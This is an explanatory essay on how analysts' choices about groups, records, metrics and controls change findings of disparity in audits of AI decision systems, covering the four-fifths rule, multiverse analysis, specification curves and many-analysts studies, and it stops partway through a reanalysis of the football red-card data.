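# How Data-Analysis Choices Change Findings of Group Disparity, and What a Robustness Audit of AI Decision Systems Would Require

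## How a finding of group disparity is made, and where choices enter

A group disparity is a difference in how a decision process treats different groups of people, or how well it serves them. The characteristic an analyst uses to group people when measuring such differences, such as race or sex, is called a protected attribute. Employers use software to screen job applicants, lenders use it to score borrowers, and public agencies use it to choose whom to help or investigate. Some of these systems have failed particular groups badly. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) cites the Dutch childcare benefits system, whose algorithm was much more likely to accuse immigrants of fraud. Regulators, companies and researchers therefore audit such systems. They take records of who received which decision, compute a disparity metric (a number that summarises how differently the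 system treats two or more groups) and compare it with a standard.

A measured group disparity depends on a series of choices, many of which have more than one defensible answer. Two careful analysts with the same records can reach opposite verdicts. A verdict here is the result an audit reports against its stated criterion, which can be pass, fail or inconclusive. Social scientists have had the same problem with their own findings and have developed ways to measure how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. A robustness audit applies those methods to AI decision systems. It reports how the verdict changes across a declared set of reasonable choices, and separates that variation from sampling error.

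### From records to a verdict

An auditor begins by choosing a population, which in hiring means deciding who counts as an applicant. *Questions & Answers*, a commentary on US hiring rules from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies, defines an applicant as someone who has indicated an interest in the job. The employer's practice determines whether they must complete a form or can simply say they are interested. The calculation excludes anyone who withdraws, formally or informally.

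The analyst must next decide which groups to compare. The EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), the rules on which that commentary is based, list five racial and ethnic categories for record-keeping. The census data that Simson and colleagues used has nine race categories, and an analyst can compare all nine or compare white people with everyone else. The analyst also needs a rule for very small groups. The EEOC asks for a determination only where a group makes up at least about 2% of the local labour force or of the applicants, whereas *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) leaves out any group with fewer than 25 people in the test data. Both thresholds are practical conventions, and another auditor could reasonably choose different ones.

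Some records are also incomplete, because people decline to state their race or leave fields blank. An analyst can drop those records, fill the gaps with estimates, or treat "missing" as a category. Tomar notes that in some settings the rate of missing data differs by group, so dropping incomplete records removes more people from one group than from the other.

The analyst must also define the outcome. UCI Adult, the most popular dataset in algorithmic fairness research, splits income into two categories at $50,000. Simson and colleagues call that threshold arbitrary and cite earlier work in which it greatly affected prediction accuracy for certain groups.

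Someone then trains a model, choosing which variables to include, how to code them and what type of model to fit. The model produces scores, and a cutoff turns the scores into decisions. The usual default is 0.5, but an agency with money to help only a tenth of the population will select the tenth in greatest need, and the disparity at that cutoff can differ considerably from the disparity at 0.5. Finally, someone chooses a metric and a criterion.

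### The metrics

The simplest metrics use only the selection rate, the number of people selected from a group divided by the number of applicants from that group. The impact ratio of a group *g* is

impact ratio(*g*) = selection rate of *g* ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Under the four-fifths rule in the EEOC guidelines, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, the American legal term for a substantially different rate of selection that disadvantages a group. If an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants, the last three groups' ratios to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and only the ratio for American Indian applicants is below 0.8.

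The agencies describe the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb and sometimes depart from it. In one EEOC example, a ban on hiring people with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The ratio of acceptance rates and the ratio of rejection rates are both fair summaries of the same data, but they give very different impressions of the disparity when most applicants pass.

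Federal support for the rule is weakening. In 2026 OPM, the US government's personnel office, removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations after the Justice Department issued an opinion that they were unlawful, and the EEOC has sent its own rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The statute's disparate impact provisions stay in force whatever happens to the guidelines, as National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes.

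Research on machine learning more often uses differences than ratios. Write Ŷ = 1 for a positive decision and Y = 1 for a positive true outcome, such as an applicant who really would do the job well. The demographic parity gap is the largest difference between groups in the share of people who receive the positive decision:

demographic parity gap = max P(Ŷ = 1 | *g*) − min P(Ŷ = 1 | *g*)

with the maximum and minimum taken over all the groups compared. The equalized odds difference also uses the true outcome. A group's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of its Y = 1 members who receive the positive decision, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the same share among its Y = 0 members. The metric is the larger of the two gaps:

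equalized odds difference = max { max TPR − min TPR, max FPR − min FPR }

Both metrics range from 0, meaning no gap, to 1. Calculating the equalized odds difference requires true outcomes, but in hiring, an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. The analyst must therefore also choose a stand-in for the true outcome.

### A hiring example

Suppose a company's model screens 1,000 applicants. Group A has 600, and the model selects 300 of them, a rate of 50%. Group B has 400 and consists of two subgroups: the model selects 129 of the 300 people in B1 and 35 of the 100 in B2. Of the 400 records for B, 60 are incomplete, and the model selected none of those 60 people. (The figures are invented.)

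| Analysis | Selected / counted | Selection rate | Impact ratio against A | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B as one group | 164 / 400 | 41% | 0.82 | passes |
| B2 on its own | 35 / 100 | 35% | 0.70 | fails |
| B as one group, 60 incomplete records dropped | 164 / 340 | 48% | 0.96 | passes easily |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. The demographic parity gap changes in the same way, from 9 percentage points to 15, then to just under 2.

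Splitting a group can never raise the lowest impact ratio, because the rate for B is a weighted average of the rates for B1 and B2, and one of the two must be at or below it. An analyst who wants a passing result therefore has a reason to pool groups. There are also honest reasons to pool, chiefly that small groups give noisy rates. Whether federal guidance calls for separate comparisons depends on who is in B1 and B2. If they are separate ethnic groups, each is large enough for the EEOC to expect its own comparison. If they are the men and women of one ethnic group, the employer does not have to compare them separately with A, but it must keep the records, and an apparent exclusion of a subgroup may still suggest discrimination.

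Dropping the 60 records shrinks the denominator but not the numerator, so B's rate rises. Whether dropping them is legitimate depends on why they are incomplete, which the data file may not show. If the applicants lost interest halfway through the form, they withdrew, and the federal guidance excludes them from the count. If the software rejected them because a field was blank, dropping them deletes 60 of the audited system's rejections from the data.

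### Three sources of variation

Sampling error is the variation that comes from having observed these 1,000 applicants and not another 1,000. For the pooled ratio of 0.82, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.95. The other two ratios in the table, 0.70 and 0.96, can fall just outside this interval because it reflects only chance in who applied and who got through, under one fixed way of grouping people and counting records. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.78 to 0.86, but the other two ratios would not change.

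For small samples, the EEOC checks whether changing one hire would reverse which group has the higher selection rate. Suppose an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. One more Black hire in place of a white one would put the Black rate ahead, at 20% against just under 19%, so without other evidence the agencies would not assume adverse impact. The invented company's pooled result is only somewhat less sensitive to small changes, since five fewer selections from B would turn the pass into a fail. Its 9-point gap is hard to attribute to chance, because equal underlying rates would produce a gap that wide only about once in 200 such rounds. The EEOC guidelines allow a finding of adverse impact above 0.8 where the difference is both statistically and practically significant, so the company's pass depends on treating 0.8 as the only criterion.

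Evaluation decisions are the choices an auditor makes when measuring a finished system, such as which groups to compare and which records to count. The three rows of the table differ only in these choices. The model and its decisions are the same in every row, so evaluation decisions can affect whether an audit finds a disparity in this deployed model.

Choices about how to score a model can greatly change a finding of disparity. Simson and colleagues trained models to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance, then scored each model in 28 ways: two ways of grouping race, two rules on leaving out small groups, and seven choices of whom to test on, including everybody, only US citizens, and only residents of Los Angeles. One model, picked because its scores varied by a typical amount, had an equalized odds difference of 0.638 when every race category was compared on the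 full test data, and 0, meaning no measured disparity, under another combination. The 28 ways do not all deserve equal weight. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving subgroups out, and a test on one city is a poor substitute for a test on the whole population. Tiny groups probably also account for some of the spread. The two smallest race categories together made up 0.33% of the training data, and a true positive rate computed on a handful of people can easily be 0 or 1. Even so, anybody looking for a flattering score could have found one without changing the model, a practice the researchers call fairness hacking.

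Design decisions are the choices a builder makes when constructing a system, such as how to fill in missing values, which model to train and where to put the cutoff. Simson and colleagues varied nine of them, which gave 61,440 combinations. Changing any of these decisions produces a different system, so the results help show whether the disparity was avoidable, but not whether the deployed system is fair to the people it has already scored. If the builder could have had an equally accurate model with half the gap, that is a serious criticism of the model it chose. When procedures are about equally valid, the EEOC guidelines tell employers to prefer the one with less adverse impact.

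Design decisions also affect whether a disparity persists after retraining. Companies refit their models as new data arrives, and a gap that depends on how someone binned the income variable, or on the seed (the number that fixes a computation's random steps), may vanish or double in the next version. Tomar built an audit that recommends one of several methods for reducing bias, and found that rerunning it with a different seed changed the recommendation in 53.8% of comparisons. The new seed also changed which rows entered the sample, so the algorithms' random steps account for only part of that figure.

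The same operation can be a design decision or an evaluation decision. Leaving out small groups is a design decision when they are dropped from the training data and an evaluation decision when they are dropped from the test data. A cutoff is part of the design if the company has fixed it. But if a vendor sells raw scores and each client picks its own cutoff, the auditor has to assume one, which makes it part of the evaluation. When an audit pools both kinds of decision into a single range of results, readers cannot tell whether the measurement or the model is unstable.

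### Raw gaps, adjusted gaps and the estimand

Some analysis choices change the question a study answers. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, argue that every quantitative study should name its estimand, the exact quantity it aims to estimate, and define it without reference to any statistical model. The estimand includes the population and whatever the comparison holds constant.

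In the hiring example, suppose that an independent panel later rates every applicant and judges 300 of the 600 people in A and 128 of the 400 in B to be qualified. Suppose also that the model had selected 75% of the qualified and 25% of the unqualified applicants in both groups. The totals are then the same as before, with 225 + 75 = 300 selected from A and 96 + 68 = 164 from B, so the raw gap in selection rates is still 9 points. After adjustment for the panel's rating, the gap is zero. The equalized odds difference is also zero if the panel's rating is used as the true outcome, because that metric compares selection rates only among people with the same outcome.

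The raw gap measures how much less often applicants from B get through, and the adjusted gap measures how differently the model treats applicants with the same rating, so neither corrects the other. Which one an auditor should use depends on the claim being tested and on how the panel rated applicants. If panel members gave applicants from B lower ratings for reasons unrelated to the job, adjusting for those ratings hides the disparity the audit was meant to find. Under the EEOC guidelines, the raw selection rates first show whether there is adverse impact, and the employer then has to justify the procedure by showing that it is valid for the job. An analyst who adds control variables to a regression one after another can switch from measuring the raw gap to measuring the adjusted one without deciding to.

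In the hiring table, the 0.82 describes B as a whole and the 0.70 describes B2, so both can be true. Whether the 0.82 and the 0.96 conflict depends on what is known about the 60 people with incomplete records. If the company knows that they withdrew, the 0.82 describes everyone who started an application and the 0.96 describes everyone who stayed in. If nobody knows why the records are incomplete, an auditor who wants the ratio among people who stayed in has two rival estimates of it, and the data don't justify reporting only one.

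## Multiverse analysis and specification curves

When the data support more than one analysis, a researcher can run all of them and publish every result. Social scientists have developed several methods for doing this since the 1980s. They call one complete set of analysis choices, such as a row of the hiring table above, a specification. Each specification yields one result. The methods differ in which choices they vary and how they summarise the results.

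### Extreme bounds

The oldest of these methods came out of Leamer's (1983) complaint, in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, that economists fitted many models, perhaps thousands, and published the one or few they found pleasing. He called a conclusion fragile if minor changes in the assumptions could reverse it, and he wanted researchers to test their own conclusions for fragility.

Leamer's example was the death penalty. He analyzed 1950 murder rates in 44 American states with a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one variable while holding others fixed. When he included all his variables, each additional execution appeared to prevent about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7.

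Leamer then imagined five researchers with different theories of crime. Each researcher decides which variables must stay in the model and which are doubtful, and may drop the doubtful ones or combine them in any proportion. Leamer calculated the lowest and highest estimates each researcher could reach. A "right winger", who insists only on the punishment variables, always finds that executions deter murder, with estimates from 0.9 to 22.6 murders prevented per execution. A "bleeding heart", who insists only on the economic variables, can find anything from 25.6 murders prevented per execution to 12.4 caused. Only two of the five researchers could be sure of the direction of the effect. Leamer concluded that any inference about deterrence from these data was too fragile to believe.

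An early reply, *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, proved that the bounds depend only on the F-statistic, a standard measure of how much worse a model fits without certain variables, and argued that they therefore add nothing to traditional methods. It also called the method as arbitrary as the selective reporting it was meant to replace. Leamer's own results partly support this criticism, because the five researchers do not all reach the same conclusion.

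His distinction between two kinds of uncertainty has lasted better. A larger sample reduces sampling uncertainty but doesn't change the uncertainty about whether the model is right, and the data contain no information about how large that second uncertainty is.

### Multiverse and multimodel analysis

Leamer's example changed only which variables the model included. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, examined the earlier steps of excluding, transforming and coding raw records. Each step usually has several reasonable options, so one set of raw data can produce many data sets for analysis. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists these options, builds a data set for every possible combination, runs the same analysis on each and reports all the results.

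Their example was a published claim that women's religiosity depends on a combination of their current fertility and whether they are single or in a committed relationship. The original analysis gave a p-value of 0.012 (slides by Tuerlinckx, Vanpaemel and colleagues, 2019). A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no such effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Almost all of the 180 versions of the analysis in the multiverse had large p-values, according to *An Explorable Multiverse Analysis of Durante et al. (2013)*, an interactive reconstruction. Steegen and her co-authors judged the effect too fragile to take seriously.

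Young and Holsteen (2017), in *Model Uncertainty and Robustness*, vary the data and the model together. Their multimodel analysis covers all combinations of possible controls (the variables a regression holds fixed), along with variable definitions, the mathematical form of the model, and the methods for estimating it and its standard errors. They call the resulting spread of estimates the modelling distribution. Researchers still name a preferred estimate, but readers can see where it falls in that distribution.

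Other researchers have collected alternative specifications by giving many teams the same data, as in a study of red cards in football. Simson and colleagues applied multiverse analysis to machine learning to build their 61,440 combinations.

### The specification curve

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015), a draft of an article published in 2020, added a statistical test of the whole set of results. The method is to list the specifications, plot the results and test them jointly.

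To make the list of analyses, the researcher writes down every decision needed to turn the hypothesis into a calculation, and the reasonable options for each. The researcher then combines the options and removes any combination that is statistically invalid, inconsistent with the theory or redundant. For example, taking the logarithm of *x* + 1 and taking the logarithm of *x* + 1.1 are almost the same analysis, so only one belongs on the list. If the list is too long to run in full, the researcher can run a random sample of it instead.

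Simonsohn and his co-authors tried this on a much-disputed 2014 study by Jung and colleagues, which reported that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people find them less threatening and take fewer precautions. Jung and colleagues analysed 92 hurricanes, leaving out the two deadliest, Katrina and Audrey, after finding that the model fitted poorly when they were included. The reanalysis used two measures of a name's femininity, two types of regression, two scales for storm damage, six forms of the prediction and three sets of controls. These give 144 combinations, and twelve ways of excluding extreme storms bring the total to 1,728.

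Even this list omits a major decision about which storms to include. Jung and colleagues studied only Atlantic hurricanes on one official list, and adding named tropical storms would have more than doubled the sample. Simonsohn and his co-authors called adding them a sensible check but left it out because most studies cannot expand their data so easily.

In the second step, the researcher sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and plots them as a curve. A grid beneath the curve has one row for each option, and the marks in each column show which options produced the estimate above. The hurricane estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 additional deaths when a hurricane had a feminine name. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 were positive, but only 37 were statistically significant.

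Critics had already published four letters about the original study, but they disagreed about how to handle storm damage. The specification curve made much of that dispute unnecessary, because even with the original set of storms and treatment of damage, changing almost any other choice made the effect non-significant.

### The joint test

Readers cannot judge 1,704 positive estimates out of 1,728 as they would judge that many coin tosses, because every specification reuses the same storms. If chance happens to put a few deadly storms under feminine names, most of the estimates will be positive together. The joint test therefore measures what the same list of specifications would produce if names had no effect:

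1. Choose a number that summarises the whole curve and calculate it for the real data. Simonsohn and his co-authors use three: the median estimate, the share of estimates with the majority sign, and the share that have that sign and are also significant.
2. Shuffle the column of names among the storms. The rest of the data stays as it was, but any link between names and deaths is now accidental, so the null hypothesis is true.
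3. Rerun all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and calculate the same number.
4. Repeat the shuffling and rerunning many times. The hurricane test used 500 shuffles.
5. Count how often the shuffled data give a number at least as extreme as the real one. That share is the p-value, with exact ties counting half.

In 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets, at least 37 specifications were significant. The p-value for that test is therefore 0.85, and the real curve looks like one that chance could easily produce.

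Shuffling is valid here because any storm could have received any name. The test's false-positive rate therefore stays at 5% even if some specifications are faulty. A supplement to the 2020 article *Specification curve analysis* reports simulations of data with no real effect, analysed with an unsuitable type of regression. The individual regressions gave significant results more than 40% of the time, while the joint tests did so about 5% of the time.

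Those simulations used the bootstrap, which is also the version for data without random assignment. The analyst first subtracts the estimated effect from the outcome, so that the null hypothesis holds, and then creates new data sets by drawing rows at random with replacement. An audit of real hiring records that adjusts for qualifications would need this version, because shuffling applicants' race would also break any link between race and qualifications. The usual null hypothesis, that the gap is zero, is also a poor match for many audits, because an auditor applying the four-fifths rule wants to know whether a ratio is below 0.8.

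### Distinctively Black names

The second data set came from an experiment on discrimination. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés and randomly gave each one either a distinctively Black name, such as Jamal or Lakisha, or a name such as Greg or Emily. They concluded that résumés with Black names received fewer callbacks, and that improving a résumé increased callbacks less when it had a Black name.

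Simonsohn and colleagues tested both conclusions with the same 90 specifications, which combined two types of regression, three samples (everyone, men only, women only) and fifteen definitions of résumé quality. The table gives the joint p-values in brackets.

| Finding | Median estimate | Estimates with the predicted sign | Predicted sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1.63 more deaths (0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (0.850) |
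| Black names receive fewer callbacks | 3.1 percentage points fewer (below 0.002) | 90 of 90 (0.125) | 85 of 90 (below 0.002) |
| Black names benefit less from a better résumé | 2.0 percentage points less (0.030) | 79 of 90 (0.13) | 13 of 90 (0.162) |

The gap in callbacks was robust, but the fact that all 90 estimates had the same sign was not itself statistically significant (p = 0.125). Because ties count half, this p-value means that all 90 estimates had the same sign in about a quarter of the shuffled data sets. An auditor's finding that all 90 analyses show a gap in the same direction is therefore weaker evidence on its own than it sounds.

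The evidence for the second conclusion is much weaker, with only one of the three tests significant. Bertrand and Mullainathan had reported that better résumés significantly helped only applicants without Black names. They had not reported a test of whether the benefit differed between the two groups. Simonsohn and his co-authors found no significant difference in either of the original paper's specifications.

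The 90 specifications are a less demanding test of the callback gap than their number suggests. The experimenters varied résumé quality independently of the names, so the definition of quality should hardly affect the average gap between names. Without the fifteen definitions of quality, only six specifications remain. Simonsohn and his co-authors acknowledge that the set is better suited to testing the second conclusion.

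### Padded grids

Adding options that make no difference to a multiverse analysis can make a finding look robust, and adding bad options can hide a real effect. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, show how quickly bad options can affect most specifications. Five decisions with two options each give 32 specifications. If each decision has one best option, only one of the 32 specifications, about 3%, uses the best option for every decision. With three options per decision, the share falls to 0.4%.

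Del Giudice and Gangestad treat analysis options as equivalent only if they measure the same thing about equally well and estimate the same effect with similar precision. Such options belong in one multiverse (they call this a Type E decision). If one option is clearly better, the researcher should use it and drop the others (Type N). If nobody knows which is better, the researcher should analyse the alternatives separately and compare them (Type U).

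They give several examples of published multiverses that break these rules. One study of technology use and adolescent well-being included more than 15,000 shortened versions of its questionnaires. A full 25-item questionnaire had a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that about 80% of the variation in scores was signal, but the expected reliability of a single item was only about 0.14. Such noisy measures predictably weaken the estimated effect.

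A simulation shows how much harm a mechanical approach can do. It included 300 people in whom inflammation directly increases depression, with a true effect of 0.20 on a standardised scale. Combining 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of controls and 4 rules for extreme values produced 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01 and only 27% of the estimates were significant, so a reader would probably have dismissed a real effect.

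Much of the trouble came from controlling for fatigue. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, so fatigue is a collider, and controlling for a collider distorts the relationship between its causes. Del Giudice and Gangestad then kept only the options they could defend. Since a real researcher might not know whether fatigue was a collider or a step between inflammation and depression, they built a separate multiverse for each possibility, with six specifications in each. The six that correctly left fatigue out gave estimates between 0.14 and 0.16, all significant, while the six that controlled for it gave estimates between −0.04 and 0.01.

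Careful selection reduced 1,216 confusing results to one clear disagreement between two accounts of fatigue. The data fitted both accounts equally well, so the selection did not show which was right, but researchers could try to settle the question with other evidence.

Control variables cause the same difficulty in studies of disparity. Leamer's method and multimodel analysis both vary them freely, but raw and adjusted gaps are different quantities. In a 2018 draft quoted by Del Giudice and Gangestad, Simonsohn and his co-authors warned that analyses with and without certain controls address different questions and usually do not belong in the same robustness test. An auditor who plotted both gaps on one specification curve could mistake the difference between them for instability in the result.

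Simonsohn and his co-authors accept that only an expert can decide which specifications are valid, and that experts will disagree. They see the specification curve as a way to find the source of the disagreement. Two researchers may disagree about which specifications are valid, or they may accept the same set but have published results from different specifications within it. In the second case, publishing the results from the whole set removes the conflict.

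Two papers from 2026 use more systematic methods to select specifications. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) limits each multiverse to specifications consistent with an explicit causal diagram that someone is willing to defend. When this restriction was applied to three well-known multiverses, one result still looked fragile, another's instability came from specifications that no diagram justified, and the verdict on the third was reversed. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI agents list specifications for published studies, which are then screened using written validity rules. The rules excluded one study's own sample because its cases were selected on a variable that the treatment could have affected. In both papers, the verdict depends on the rules for what counts as valid, but readers can inspect and dispute those rules.

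### Why a share of specifications is not a probability

The percentage of specifications that find a disparity depends on which specifications the researcher lists and how finely the researcher divides each decision. Because the specifications are not a random sample from a population of possible analyses, finding a disparity in 90% of them does not mean there is a 90% chance that the disparity is real.

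In the hiring example, two of the three analyses passed the four-fifths rule. If the auditor replaced the single rule for dropping incomplete records with ten slightly different ones, all of which gave a pass, eleven of twelve analyses would pass. The pass rate would rise from 67% to 92% without any new information about the model. Removing redundant specifications helps, but there is no exact threshold for redundancy.

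The same problem affects averages and plots. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, warn that density plots show the estimates as a smooth curve and leave out the choices behind them. Readers can easily mistake the peak for the most probable answer, which earlier researchers called an "illusion of probability".

The joint test does not depend on this mistake, because it compares the observed share with the shares that the same list produces when the null hypothesis is true. Adding weak specifications to the list does not raise the test's false positive rate, but it can reduce its power to detect real effects, so a high joint p-value, like the one for hurricanes, does not prove that there is no effect.

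Some researchers weight specifications unequally, for instance by how well each model fits the data. This can help when the specifications are competing models of the same outcome. It is less useful for many evaluation decisions, since model fit is not evidence of whether a person who abandoned a form counts as an applicant. Someone would have to choose the weights for such decisions by judgement.

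Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026) take a more descriptive approach in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*. They represent each specification by a distribution that includes the uncertainty around its estimate, and measure the distances between these distributions. Two specifications with the same estimate can be far apart if one is much less precise. The method requires all specifications to estimate the same quantity, because otherwise a large distance might only mean that their targets differ.

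### Choosing analyses to make an effect vanish

Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, describe null hacking, the search for a null result and the reverse of the more familiar search for a significant one. A critic who repeats a famous study gains more attention by overturning it than by confirming it, and has as much freedom in the analysis as the original researchers. The critic can produce a null result by adding so many controls, or controls so closely related to the variable of interest, that the estimates become unstable, or by using an unnecessarily strict significance test. Announcing the analysis in advance doesn't prevent this, because a critic can announce choices that make a null result likely.

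Their case was an experiment on whether asking people about "being a voter", instead of about "voting", makes them more likely to vote. A repeat with more than 14 times as many people found no effect. Bryan and earlier co-authors objected that it took place before obscure primary elections, and the critics of the original finding ran another experiment around higher-profile elections. Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the new data with a specification curve and a second method meant to limit arbitrary choices, and concluded that the original effect had replicated. Bryan was an author of the original study, and all three researchers behind the reanalysis state that they are not impartial. The journal has since issued a correction to their article. Their argument about incentives doesn't depend on how the dispute ends.

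A company undergoing a fairness audit usually wants a null result. It can add controls that correlate closely with race until the estimated gap is too uncertain to be significant, then report that it found no significant disparity. An opponent of the company has the opposite incentive. A specification curve constrains both sides because selective choices are harder to hide in a whole family of analyses than in a single one.

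But each side can still choose the family of specifications. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, note that selecting the important combinations gives the researcher another degree of freedom, and they recommend registering the selection in advance. A padded list can also be registered, so the researcher needs to publish a reason for each option too.

### Interpreting the estimates or the specifications

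Proponents of these methods disagree about what readers should take from the results. Linde, Sun and Chan call a reading estimate-centric if it treats the spread of results as meaningful by itself, and specification-centric if it always ties a result to the choices that produced it. Steegen and her co-authors suggested ways of averaging p-values, but they did not want to reduce a multiverse to a single number or set a threshold for calling an effect robust. Simonsohn and his co-authors want both a joint test and a search for the decisions that matter. A 2026 review by Modrák, which Linde, Sun and Chan cite, found that about a quarter of published multiverse analyses were estimate-centric.

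A recent dispute shows the danger of relying on estimates without examining the specifications behind them. In 2025 Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications, counted the significant results and their directions, and concluded that findings in political science lacked robustness. Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were poorly justified and violated the assumptions of regression. The estimates became more stable after most of the unjustified specifications were removed. Ganslmeier and Vlandas answered that their method lets researchers see which assumptions matter most, a more modest claim than their original one.

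Finding the choices that matter is difficult when there are thousands of specifications. A full specification curve becomes unreadable, and Simonsohn and his co-authors plotted only a few hundred of their 1,728 hurricane results. One alternative is to regress the estimates on the choices to measure how much each one moves them. Linde, Sun and Chan object that this can miss choices that matter only in combination. They instead build a decision tree that splits the results by analysis choice, then prune it until only the most influential choices and combinations remain. For a company that fails an audit under some specifications, such a tree would be more useful than the percentage it failed, because it could show, for example, that the failures occur only when the auditor separates two ethnic groups.

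Some researchers also want to know which individual specifications show an effect. Picking out the significant ones afterwards is misleading, because with enough tests some will be significant by chance. Post-selection inference corrects for this. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) extends one version to clustered data, such as applicants grouped by employer. The method calculates how much each cluster contributes to moving the estimate away from the null value, then randomly flips the signs of these contributions many times to see how large their total could be by chance. Its guarantee holds only approximately, improves as the number of clusters grows, and does not cover cases in which a few clusters dominate.

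*E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* (2026) addresses studies that combine several treatments, outcomes and subpopulations. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence. When the null hypothesis is true, its average is at most 1, so it reaches 20 or more at most 5% of the time. The average of e-values from overlapping analyses is also a valid e-value, even if researchers don't know how the analyses depend on one another. An auditor who compares many pairs of groups under many specifications has a similar problem, because some gaps will look significant even if the system treats every group alike.

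## Experiments in which many analysts study the same data

A multiverse contains only the analyses that its author thought of and considered reasonable. Some researchers have instead given many analysts the same data and question, had them work separately, and compared their answers. The best-known of these experiments tested for racial disparity in football referees' decisions.

### Twenty-nine teams and one question about red cards

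In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match, and the referee often has to judge whether a foul was deliberate. The data covered 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in 2012–13, and every referee they had played under in their careers. For each of 146,028 player-referee pairs, the data included the number of matches and red cards. Two people rated skin tone on a five-point scale for the 1,586 players who had photographs available.

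Twenty-nine teams, with 61 analysts in total, each chose their own method. They commented on one another's methods before seeing one another's results, and could then revise their own methods. The organisers converted the results to odds ratios to compare them. Each ratio is the odds of a red card for players with the darkest skin rating divided by the odds for players with the lightest, so 1 means no difference.

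The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found that darker-skinned players received significantly more red cards, nine found no significant difference, and none found a significant difference in the other direction. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. All accounted for the number of matches, but the player's position was the only other variable that more than half of them used.

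The full range exaggerates how far apart most teams were, since 20 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.18 and 1.48. The verdicts followed the estimates only loosely, as five of the teams' results show:

| Type of regression | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 0.89 | 0.49 to 1.60 | no |
| Multilevel | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.05 | yes |
| Linear probability | 1.28 | 0.77 to 2.13 | no |
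| Logistic | 1.28 | 1.04 to 1.57 | yes |
| Poisson | 2.93 | 0.11 to 78.66 | no |

Two teams had the same estimate, 1.28, but only one found it statistically significant, because the other's confidence interval was much wider. The two teams had used different types of regression and different numbers of control variables. Another team found a difference of only 3% in the odds that was significant, while the largest estimate was not.

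Silberzahn and colleagues found little about the analysts that explained why their results differed. Team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data were almost unrelated to their later findings. The nine teams with the most statistical training reported significant effects somewhat more often than the rest (78% against 68%), but their estimates varied just as much. Analyses that other analysts rated highly gave much the same results as those rated poorly. With only 29 teams, a weak relationship could easily have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign that a few incompetent teams caused the disagreement.

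One team's leader noticed that controlling for a player's club and league might explain why some teams had found nothing significant. The file recorded each player's club in 2014, which was often not his club when he received the card, so several analysts doubted that the control was valid. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their models without them, then let each team decide which version to submit. The published results therefore still disagreed after the teams had received peer comments, held a group discussion and had a chance to revise their analyses.

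At the end, the analysts rated several possible conclusions. The most popular, with 78% agreeing, was that darker-skinned players receive more red cards for unknown reasons. Far fewer attributed the difference to referee bias.

### Four questions in one

In 2021 two sociologists at LMU Munich argued that the teams had disagreed mainly because they were answering different questions. In the teams' reports they found at least four:

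- Some teams measured the raw gap, meaning how much more often darker-skinned players are sent off.
- Most tried to measure discrimination. They wanted to know whether referees treat players differently because of their skin tone, so they held constant other reasons for a red card, such as playing in defence.
- Some looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and checked whether skin tone was among the predictors.
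- Some were exploring, and deliberately used unusual methods to widen the range of results in the experiment.

A control variable that helps answer one of these questions can distort the answer to another. For example, the number of goals a player has scored may help predict red cards. But a player who has been sent off has less time to score, so controlling for goals distorts an estimate of discrimination.

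One could test this argument by sorting the teams by question and checking whether those with the same question agreed, but most of the reports were too vague for that. The sociologists instead picked the question about discrimination and used a multiverse analysis to imitate a crowd of analysts who all had that question in mind. They ran logistic regressions, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, on 371,813 records of a player in a match. For each of age, height and weight, the models either omitted the variable or entered it as a straight line or a curve. They omitted position or coded it in 5 or 12 categories. They controlled for club, for the country of the league or for neither, and included or omitted the player's share of victories. These choices give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 models.

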